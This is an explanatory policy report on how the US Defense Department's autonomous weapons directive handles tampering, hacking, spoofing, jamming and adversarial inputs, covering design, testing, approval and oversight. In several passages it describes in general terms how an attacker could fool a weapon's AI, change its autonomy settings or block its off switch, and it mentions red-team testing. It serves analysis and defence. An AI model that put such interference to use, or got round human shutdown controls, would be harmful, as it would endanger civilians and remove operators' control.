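# How the US Department of Defense addresses tampering and hacking risks in autonomous weapons policy

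## What the policy covers and which threats it names

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the main US policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. It sets rules for how the armed forces design, test, approve and use them. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first edition on November 21, 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement, which took effect on January 25, 2023.

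Both editions aim to make failures less likely and less harmful, in particular failures that could lead a weapon to attack something its commanders did not mean to attack. Hacking and tampering enter the policy by this route, as possible causes of failure. The department bans no weapon because of them. Contrary to a number of news reports, it does not ban autonomous weapons at all, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, which appears in some of the newer documents.)

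### Scope and definitions

The directive applies to every organisation inside the department, including the military services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency is not part of the department, so the directive would not cover an armed drone that the agency developed and flew on its own authority.

The directive also does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (by laser or wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance or any system that is not a weapon. The exclusion of cyberspace capabilities applies to software that the United States might use to attack an enemy's networks, but the directive still covers an enemy's cyberattack on a US missile or drone.

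The exclusion of systems that are not weapons is less clear-cut. In *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the department still pictures an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition. They write that software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike can also "select and engage", and that the definition should cover it. A hacker who altered a target list in such software could misdirect a weapon that nobody had tampered with and that met every design requirement.

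The policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. The idea is older than the current interest in AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s and arguably meets the definition.

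A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is meant to engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A familiar example is the "fire and forget" missile, which homes in without further help after a person picks the target. A target group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm sets out to attack one formation but arrives to find that the tanks have scattered. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

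A weapon may be capable of more autonomy than its users allow. The Altius drone, made by the US defense company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Just Security concludes that the Altius is a potentially autonomous weapon being used as a semi-autonomous one. If such a restraint is a software setting, an intruder who changed it could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

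The directive does not require manual control of each attack. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as judgment about how, when, where and why people employ a weapon. Officials do not always describe the directive's categories accurately. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, a department official cites the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

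### How the directive defines failure

The Department of Defense defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as designed. Its open-ended list of causes includes human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding mistakes, as well as enemy cyberattack, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. The 2012 list is nearly identical. The hostile actions listed work in different ways and require an opponent to have different kinds of access.

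Tampering in the narrow sense means altering the device. Someone with physical access in a factory, in a depot or after capture could swap a component, disable a safety mechanism or copy the design. The weapon might then refuse to fire, fire too early or report a false status to its operator. An opponent can also study a captured weapon to learn how to defeat the rest of the stock. The policy's list of causes doesn't use the word "tampering", but it includes supply-chain infiltration, which is one way to tamper with a weapon. A separate design rule calls for anti-tamper mechanisms.

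An attacker can hack a weapon's software without coming near the weapon, perhaps through a network, a maintenance computer, an update or code from a supplier whose system was compromised. The attacker could in principle change which objects count as targets, where the weapon may operate or what it does when something goes wrong. Many copies of a weapon usually run the same software, so one successful intrusion could affect a whole fleet.

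An opponent can deceive a weapon's sensors without access to its hardware or code. Spoofing means feeding a system false signals or data. A counterfeit satellite-navigation signal could make a drone misjudge its position and attack outside the area its commander had set. A decoy draws fire to a dummy target. Weapons that use AI to recognise objects are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are images, patterns or signals designed to make the model misclassify what it senses. In all these cases, the weapon can strike the wrong object or ignore its intended target even if its hardware and code are working as built.

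Jamming drowns out the signals that a weapon needs for communication, navigation or sensing. Most current drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, and according to CSIS they crash or drift off course when they lose it. Depending on its design, a more capable weapon might abort, continue against the last target it received or begin choosing targets itself. Carter's edition required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not to select new targets after losing communications. Hicks's edition omits that sentence. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 8, 2026, would put a similar rule into law and extend it to autonomous weapons.

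Jamming is also one of the main reasons militaries want autonomy. In June 2025 Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with drones that, according to Just Security, could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal and identify targets with onboard cameras. A weapon that needs no radio link is less vulnerable to jamming, but it relies more on its own sensors and software, and there may be no one watching to notice if an opponent fools it. Protecting a weapon from jamming can therefore make it more vulnerable to another threat on the list.

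Grouping hostile acts and mistakes under one heading makes practical sense. A weapon that loses its link needs a safe response whether an enemy jammed the signal or an antenna broke, and the operator may not know which happened. Including "perceived" failures also helps, because a unit that suspects an intrusion has a problem to deal with before anyone has proved it. The two kinds of cause still differ, because engineers can estimate from past trials how often a part will fail, while an opponent studies the weapon and looks for the conditions under which it fails. The department recognises this elsewhere in the directive, where it requires weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures."

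Only the 2023 edition addresses how much failure the department will tolerate. It says that minimising failure means making unintended engagements less likely and less harmful, down "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than achieving "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

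For example, a defensive system that held its fire whenever its sensors might be deceived would never hit a friendly aircraft, but it would also let incoming missiles through. The department accepts some risk of hitting friendly aircraft in order to stop the missiles. Its policy manages the risk from hacking, and a policy that aimed to eliminate that risk would have to look quite different. The directive gives no figure for acceptable risk. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and its definition of an unintended engagement ties the limit on collateral damage to the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

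The 2023 edition of the directive covers a broader range of hostile interference than the 2012 edition. In 2012, the Department of Defense wanted to minimise failures that could make a weapon attack the wrong target or lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 edition refers instead to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which includes an enemy jamming or deceiving a weapon without taking control of it. When the new edition came out, an official described it as "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the revision, likewise told Breaking Defense that the fundamental approach of 2012 remained sound. These descriptions are fair for most of the text but understate the change on hostile interference.

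The new sentence on acceptable levels is narrower than the definition of failure, because it measures success only by unintended engagements. If an enemy hacks a drone and switches it off before it fires, the drone has failed under the definition, but no unintended engagement has taken place. Other provisions still require weapons to resist interference, but the department has made it less clear how much interference is tolerable when it does not lead to an unintended engagement.

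### The AI Ethical Principles and "Responsible AI"

Between the two editions, the department adopted general rules for artificial intelligence, the five AI Ethical Principles. The Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory body, recommended them after 15 months of consultation. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the full wording. Three of the principles require staff to exercise judgment and remain responsible for AI (responsible), take steps against unintended bias (equitable), and understand how the technology works and how its makers developed it (traceable). The other two, reliable and governable, are the most directly relevant to tampering.

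The "reliable" principle requires that AI capabilities have well-defined uses and that their "safety, security, and effectiveness" be tested within those uses throughout their life. The "governable" principle requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Neither principle mentions hacking, but testers must check security, and deactivation can stop misbehaviour whatever its cause, unless an attacker has also disabled the off switch.

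Sources differ on when the principles took effect. The 2023 directive cites a memorandum by the secretary of defense dated February 21, 2020, while Schiff's bill gives February 24 as the date of adoption. Probably, Secretary Mark Esper signed the memorandum on February 21 and the department made it public on February 24. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, announced on February 24 that Esper had directed him to adopt the principles.

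Hicks's edition made the principles part of the weapons policy, but only for weapons that use AI. Not all autonomous weapons do, as an official acknowledged in a department news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Hicks's edition also requires consistency with the department's plan for putting the principles into practice, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022. That plan has 64 lines of effort, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

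In a strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth of the Department of War (2026) redefined "Responsible AI" under the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He directed the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", and the department's chief AI officer must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

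The memorandum neither mentions nor repeals Directive 3000.09 or the five principles, and GAO still describes Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the principles. But the directive takes part of its content from the Responsible AI guidance, including the definition of "robust AI", the quality that is supposed to protect a weapon from spoofing and adversarial attack. If the department rewrites that guidance, the requirements for weapons could change without any change to the directive.

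### The text now in force

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. Bondar and Mande describe this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. However, the 2012 edition did require the department to renew it within five years or let it expire in November 2022.

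The president's order, NSPM-11, also adds suppliers to the parties that might interfere with a weapon. The causes of failure listed in the 2023 directive are mostly accidents and enemy action. The updated directive must be consistent with a policy that no "commercial entity or adversary" may be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The order came a few months after a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. It is also addressed to the director of the CIA and requires intelligence agencies to revise their own AI policies, but it does not place them under Directive 3000.09.

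The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and searches up to early December found no public revised text. This report therefore describes the requirements of the 2023 edition, though a newer, unpublished version could exist. The law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, but the Congressional Research Service mentions no requirement to inform the public.

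## Protection that must be built into the weapon

The military services and agencies that develop a weapon are responsible for making it hard to interfere with. Designers must match the protection to the harm that could follow from an unintended engagement or from "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". An armed drone that could hit a crowd therefore needs more protection than a device that can only disrupt a radar. The Department of Defense sets no fixed level of protection, and its directive provides no scale for matching protection to harm, so two programme offices could protect similar weapons to different levels.

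Every weapon under the directive needs anti-tamper mechanisms, system safety, cybersecurity, operational resilience and cyber survivability, which is the ability to keep working through a cyberattack. A weapon that uses AI must also be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The change from "loss of control" to "interfering" widened the range of harm that designers must consider. But the 2023 edition also drops hostile parties from another sentence. In 2012 the Department of Defense required weapons to be robust against failures that could lead to an unintended engagement or a takeover by outsiders. In the 2023 version, the department aims only to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

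Preventing the hijacking of a drone in flight was an explicit aim of the robustness rule in 2012, but it no longer is. Designers must still consider hijacking when they decide how much protection to build in, and the military services must still monitor whether a weapon can "resist interference".

Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 edition of the policy, describes another change in his commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The department used to write that its measures would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected against adaptive enemies, but it now writes that they will provide "sufficient confidence" of this. Scharre calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can cover every move an opponent might make.

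### Anti-tamper

The department developed anti-tamper measures largely to protect secrets, rather than to stop people from meddling with a weapon. It first set out its anti-tamper policy in memoranda of 1999 and 2001. In 2008 GAO found that the department still had no department-wide direction for carrying out the policy, and that programme managers had trouble deciding which technologies to protect. The current policy is the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), or Directive 5200.47E.

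That directive defines anti-tamper as engineering that prevents or delays the exploitation of "critical program information". The department says this term covers anything that would help an adversary "defeat, counter, copy, or reverse engineer" a US technology (quoted in Aftergood, 2008). One of the directive's two policies is to support arms sales to foreign governments while protecting the investment in that technology. Officials must confirm that a weapon meets its anti-tamper requirements before it goes abroad.

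Instruction 5000.83, the department's policy on protecting weapons programmes, has the same focus. The instruction, reprinted in full in the U.S. Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022), states that "battlefield loss and exports" expose advanced technology to reverse engineering, and directs engineers to plan anti-tamper features for systems "outside of U.S. control".

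Protecting secrets helps keep a weapon from being turned against its users. The Department of Defense lists "alteration of a system due to reverse engineering" among the things anti-tamper should impede. An opponent who cannot figure out how a captured missile works will find it harder to modify that missile or to discover a flaw that all the others share. But this protection is indirect, and by the department's definition it may only delay the opponent.

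The larger problem is how the department decides which weapons need anti-tamper protection. Under Directive 5200.47E, the need depends on how damaging it would be to lose the information and how exposed the weapon will be. A cheap drone made from commercial parts may contain no secrets worth protecting, but an altered one could kill the soldiers who launched it. Directive 3000.09 closes this gap on paper by tying protection to the harm that interference could cause. However, it does not define "anti-tamper mechanisms" or cite the anti-tamper directive. It refers designers to Instruction 5000.83, whose anti-tamper paragraph refers them back to the policy centred on protecting secrets. A programme office could follow every reference and still give little thought to misuse.

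Anti-tamper also does little about people with legitimate access to a weapon in a factory or depot. Instruction 5000.83 deals with them mainly by other means. For parts with mission-critical functions, engineers must use assured suppliers or take other precautions against a compromised supply chain, including software and hardware checks and measures against counterfeits. Engineers must also reassess a weapon's vulnerabilities after it enters service, no later than when they modify it.

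### Safety and cybersecurity

Military Standard 882E, the department's standard for system safety, comes from the field of accident prevention. Engineers list the hazards a system could create, rank each by severity and likelihood, and then remove or reduce the worst. The standard suits autonomous weapons well because it requires more thorough analysis and testing of software that controls dangerous hardware without giving a person the chance to step in. An interlock that stops a warhead from arming near friendly troops will work whether the command came from a coding error or an intruder, provided the intruder can't change the interlock too. The method is weaker at judging likelihood, because an intruder may deliberately cause a combination of events that would almost never occur by accident.

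The 2012 edition of the weapons directive cited a 2002 policy on "information assurance". According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), officials said that the department had had cybersecurity policies for decades but had applied them to weapons only in the past few years. The 2012 directive therefore held autonomous weapons to a policy that the department was not yet applying consistently to weapons in general. Instruction 8500.01, which covers cybersecurity, replaced the older approach in 2014. It requires programmes to manage cyber risk throughout a system's life, in proportion to the importance of the mission, and puts more emphasis on keeping systems available during an attack.

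The department went further in 2015, when it added cyber survivability to its main requirements manual. Weapons now had to be able to operate in a "degraded cyber environment". Guidance from 2017 told officials to put each programme in a risk category, based on its mission, its dependence on computers, the likely attackers and the effect of a compromise. GAO explains that the department had accepted that no system can be completely secure, so designers should protect the most important functions and let the others fail. An aircraft in flight, unlike an office computer, usually cannot be shut down and restarted during an attack.

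Instruction 5000.83 requires a system's design to address how it "maintains priority system functions under adverse conditions". For an autonomous weapon, someone has to decide which functions take priority. If completing the mission comes first, a survivable weapon may carry on attacking with corrupted data, but if it must above all stay within the commander's limits, it should be able to stop even when much of its software has failed. Directive 3000.09 suggests the second priority, but the general cybersecurity policies do not specify which to choose.

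### AI that resists deception

None of these measures protects a weapon whose software is intact but whose AI misreads what its sensors detect. The requirement to use "robust AI", which is absent from the 2012 edition, addresses this risk. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and they later showed that altering physical objects can have the same effect. New attacks have often defeated defences that worked against known ones.

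The directive sets resilience as a goal but does not specify how much is enough. In 2025 DARPA, the department's research agency, began a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks battlefield AI systems under realistic conditions to find their weaknesses. Such testing can reveal weaknesses before an enemy exploits them, but it cannot prove that none remain.

The drafting also leaves a gap, because the explicit duty to resist spoofing applies only to weapons that use AI. A false navigation signal can still mislead an autonomous weapon with conventional software, but its designers have to rely on the more general rule that weapons must work against enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures".

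### When communications fail

The most specific safeguard in the 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets after losing their communications link. The 2023 edition omits this rule without explanation. Scharre reviewed the new edition paragraph by paragraph and commented on the changes he considered most significant, but he did not mention this one.

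The department may have thought the old rule redundant, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The 2023 edition adds that a weapon with any autonomous mode does not qualify for the exemption from senior review for semi-autonomous weapons. A drone designed to start choosing targets when it loses its link has such a mode. The department also allowed weapons that fell outside the old rule to go to senior officials for approval, so the rule was not an outright ban.

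Still, the omission weakens the policy. The definition describes what a weapon is "intended" to do, but a jammed weapon can easily behave in ways its designers did not intend. The old rule specified what had to happen when something went wrong. An explicit rule also gives testers a simple check, because they can cut the link and see whether the weapon picks a new target.

### Switching a weapon off

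The "governable" principle requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board's October 2019 draft called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The adopted version omits "escalatory" and does not specify whether a person or the machine should do the disengaging. It permits both, but only the draft explicitly included automatic shutdown, which works without a radio link.

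Directive 3000.09 adds requirements that also apply to weapons without AI. Weapons must have clear procedures for trained operators to turn functions on and off. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed.

All of this depends on communications when the weapon is some distance away. An enemy could jam the link to keep a stop command from arriving, or learn to send valid stop commands and disarm a unit in the middle of a battle. Stricter checks on who may send the command reduce the second danger, but they add another step that can fail when an operator urgently needs to stop a weapon. Suppliers may also have access to an off switch, which the president's order of June 2026 is partly meant to prevent.

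The department has also become more dependent on remote shutdown. Under the 2012 rules, supervised defensive weapons were exempt from senior review only if they protected crewed bases or the crewed platforms that carried them. Scharre explains that this kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 edition extends the exemption to weapons that may have nobody that close, including those that defend a base or ship remotely over a network and those that protect uncrewed vehicles.

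The directive partly addresses the loss of a communications link. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing, so it must stop if jamming blocks that input. The 2012 edition had a time limit but no geographic one. Scharre concludes from the new wording that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

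These limits contain the damage from many kinds of interference, because a weapon that its operators can no longer contact will still eventually stop. They work less well if an opponent has deceived the weapon about its position or changed the limits, and they don't prevent the weapon from attacking the wrong target inside the permitted area.

Stopping also creates a risk, because an enemy can use a jammer to defend against a weapon that ends its attack whenever it needs an operator and cannot reach one. That may be acceptable for a drone over a town, where a missed attack is usually better than a mistaken one. But if a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship stops, the crew could die. The directive leaves designers and commanders to set the limits for each weapon.

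### How secure US weapons are

GAO's 2018 audit is the best-known public evidence on how well US weapons resist hacking. The auditors reviewed cybersecurity test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons and interviewed officials from nine major programmes, chosen to cover every service. The sample was too small and selective to yield a failure rate for all US weapons, and the auditors did not assess autonomous weapons separately.

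Even so, testers routinely found vulnerabilities that could endanger a weapon's mission. Using fairly simple tools, they took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed, partly because passwords were badly managed and communications were unencrypted. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quotes GAO's judgment that the department probably had "an entire generation of systems" built without adequate attention to cybersecurity. There were exceptions, including one weapon that kept out remote intruders, though not insiders, according to a news story by Lygaas.

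An operator must realise that something is wrong before using the off switch, and in several tests operators did not. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. Another made no effort to hide and still went unnoticed. When testers forced a system to reboot, its operators did not suspect an attack because they were used to unexplained crashes. In another case the intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so people had started ignoring it. Some operators who did know about an attack could not stop it, and one group needed outside help to restore its weapon.

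Some programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that a real attacker would not face the testers' limits on time and money. Their reply is convincing, because most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and in one the team had only 41 hours with the system. The tests GAO reviewed mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and did not cover counterfeit parts. Many officials nevertheless believed their weapons were secure and pointed to lists of the protective measures they had installed. Testers had repeatedly defeated such measures where programmes had set them up badly.

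These results largely reflect policies from before 2014, and programmes may have fixed some of the flaws before their weapons entered service. GAO's more recent *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the department's most expensive programmes. Fewer major programmes than a year earlier were completing cybersecurity assessments before key decisions. Among programmes on a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, 4 of 19 had completed the recommended assessments or planned to complete them before moving to another route, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Several other programmes planned to test later than the guidance recommended, when flaws are harder to fix.

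The 2026 figures show that many programmes make important decisions before they have evidence from testing. Because the figures cover when programmes tested but not what the testers found, they cannot show whether weapons have become harder to hack since 2018.

GAO also found that most programmes had no strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every attempt to gain access, even from inside its own network. More programmes were applying it than the year before, and the department has said it will write separate guidance for weapons. Some programme offices explained that their weapon had no network connection, but such a weapon still needs maintenance, and Instruction 5000.83 lists maintenance, test and training equipment among the ways into a weapon.

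## Testing and approval before a weapon is fielded

Under Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive, last publicly updated in 2023, the military service or agency that develops an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must test it. The rules apply to every acquisition route, including the fast ones for prototypes, and to programmes that the Pentagon's central test offices do not oversee.

### What the tests must cover

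Engineers begin with verification and validation. To verify a weapon, they check that its hardware and software meet the specification. To validate it, they check that a weapon built that way can do its job. For example, a seeker could meet a specification to recognise 95% of the radars in a set of images and still be useless against an enemy who hangs netting over its radars.

This work must include repeated cyber tests to confirm that the weapon can survive in "contested cyberspace". A single test at the end would be less useful because developers keep changing the code, and any change can introduce a new vulnerability.

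Testers must also put the whole weapon through trials. Engineers run developmental trials while they can still change the design, and operational trials imitate the conditions of real use, including an enemy who adapts. Testers have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when parts of a system, or several weapons, interact. If the weapon uses AI, the trials must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If a programme office never specified that the seeker must resist painted decoys, a tester could pass the AI without trying one, though testers should still catch the worst omissions because they have a general duty to test against adaptive adversaries.

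For AI weapons, testers must confirm that programmers can quickly reprogram the algorithms using new data. Troops may need such a fix within days when an enemy introduces a new decoy. An intruder would also want to use this fast update process, and Section 3 does not separately require that it be protected.

When developers change a weapon after its initial operational trials, testers must check that its critical safety features still work, using automated tools where they can. They look for new operating states and new routes between states, which typically include searching, tracking and attacking. A patch might let a weapon go from searching to attacking without first checking its position. The test could reveal that change whether a programmer made it by mistake or an intruder planted it. In 2012 the Department of Defense required tests of every new state. It now requires them "as directed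 by" the director of operational test and evaluation, so this safeguard depends on that office having enough staff to direct them.

After a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. The department's "reliable" principle calls for testing throughout a system's life, and the department applies this to weapons through monitoring and retesting. But the principle covers only a system's defined uses, and an opponent has good reason to force a weapon outside them.

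The department has also changed the standard for tests, replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence" and expecting weapons to cope only with "realistic and practicable" countermeasures, a limit that the 2012 edition did not have. Someone must therefore judge what an enemy can practicably do, which can change quickly. The directive is also inconsistent, because Section 3 still opens with the old aim "to ensure" that weapons work against adaptive adversaries and does not limit the countermeasures. A programme manager and a tester who disagreed about how far testing should go could both cite the directive.

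### Senior review

Most weapons that choose their own targets also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B in the largest programmes, and after the preliminary design review in others. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, including prototypes that the department rushes to troops, but not tests, exercises or experiments. A weapon that the department buys ready-made appears to need only the second approval.

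| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Tampering and cybersecurity | The design, including anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures, minimises the likelihood and harm of failures | The programme has put those measures in place and monitors changes in environment, data inputs and use |
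| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour in time |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The officials therefore judge a design and plans before development, and don't see evidence until the review before fielding. Both the testing and the protective design must be proportionate to the harm that a failure or outside interference could cause. A working group that includes representatives of the operational test office and the AI office supports the reviewers and advises programmes on whether they need a review. Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 edition it was not clear whom a programme should approach.

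Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks, against equipment

The defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment, although some equipment, such as a tank, usually has people in it. The exemptions may also be broader than they look. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone.

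Exempt weapons skip only the senior review. They must still meet the rules on secure design and go through all the tests that apply to them. The department's acquisition guidance must also require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in it. The waiver covers the requirements of Section 4, which contains the reviewers' checklist, and of paragraph 1.2.c, which requires their approval. The testing rules in Section 3, the design rules, the AI Ethical Principles and the services' own duty to carry out legal reviews still apply. The deputy secretary could not waive the checklist's legal review in 2012 but now can, so the services' separate duty matters more. A weapon with a waiver should still have anti-tamper protection and a record of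 tests, but the senior officials need not have checked either. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

### One weapon from design to update

A hypothetical loitering munition, a drone with a warhead, circles over an area until its AI recognises an enemy radar, then dives on it. The weapon is autonomous because no operator picks the individual radar. No exemption applies because it is used for attack rather than defence.

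Before formal development, the service shows the officials a drone design that limits area and flight time, encrypts software updates and uses electronics that erase themselves if someone opens the case. It also presents a plan to test the seeker against jamming, false navigation signals and decoys. The officials approve, and engineers build prototypes. In one trial, a false satellite signal leads the drone two kilometres outside its permitted area, so the team adds a second means of navigation and repeats the trial. Before fielding, the officials check the results and confirm that the production model has the protections the service promised.

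A year later the service prepares an update. If the update only corrects a faulty battery display, testers repeat the safety checks and the earlier approval stands. The service may need both approvals again if the update adds missile trucks to the target list, or if the algorithms, mission, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially. The department doesn't define "substantially", so a programme office has some room to describe a large change as a small one.

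If the enemy starts placing cheap transmitters beside hospitals to imitate radars, the munition becomes much more dangerous to civilians even though the service has not changed it. No senior official has to review it again, because the rule on renewed approval covers only modified weapons. The duty to monitor should lead to new tests, and commanders can stop using the weapon, but both depend on someone noticing the decoys.

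### What a clean test record can prove

The directive does not set how many successful trials would make such a weapon safe enough, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose the weapon fails in a fraction *p* of uses and the trials are independent, so the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, the chance of 299 clean trials is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so a tester who sees 299 clean trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To support a rate below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 clean trials, because 0.999^2995 is also just under 5%. Few programmes could afford to use up nearly 3,000 munitions this way, so they would have to rely partly on simulation, which adds the risk that the simulation is wrong.

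Both bounds hold only for the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose a certain pattern of reflective tape always makes the seeker mistake a bus for a radar. If no trial includes the tape, the weapon can pass all 2,995 trials, and the testers' conclusion is sound for a battlefield without the tape. But an opponent who discovers the pattern can put it on every bus in the area, and the failure rate there could approach 100%. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

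Failures caused by an opponent are rarely independent, because all the munitions run the same software. Software updates also weaken the evidence from earlier trials, which tested a slightly different weapon.

Testers can have skilled attackers search for conditions that make the weapon fail, as DARPA plans to do in its SABER programme. This finds flaws that random trials miss, but it does not produce a failure rate.

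### The offices that check the testing

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 as an independent check on weapons testing. Under Directive 3000.09, the director approves operational test plans for the largest programmes and others on the office's oversight list, and evaluates whether the weapons the office oversees have met the standards for tests against enemy action.

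On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

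Accounts of the Pentagon testing office's civilian staff before the cuts range from 82, a defense official's count in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), to 106, in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). On either count, the office lost well over half its civilians. It has since regained some posts. The authorised civilian positions listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The cyber assessment programme, which is especially relevant to hacking, fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine.

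Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. According to Breaking Defense, the gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, which covers jamming. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The drop overstates the loss of oversight because the department had cancelled or merged some of the programmes, but in other cases officials decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

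Oversight is most limited on the "middle tier" route for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing. An autonomous weapon on this route must still go through every test in Section 3, but if it is not on the list, the service that wants the weapon also largely judges its operational trials.

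The test results have also become harder for outsiders to see. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (August 2026), members of the armed services committees objected that the department had removed all the testing office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon says the cuts to the testing office will save money.

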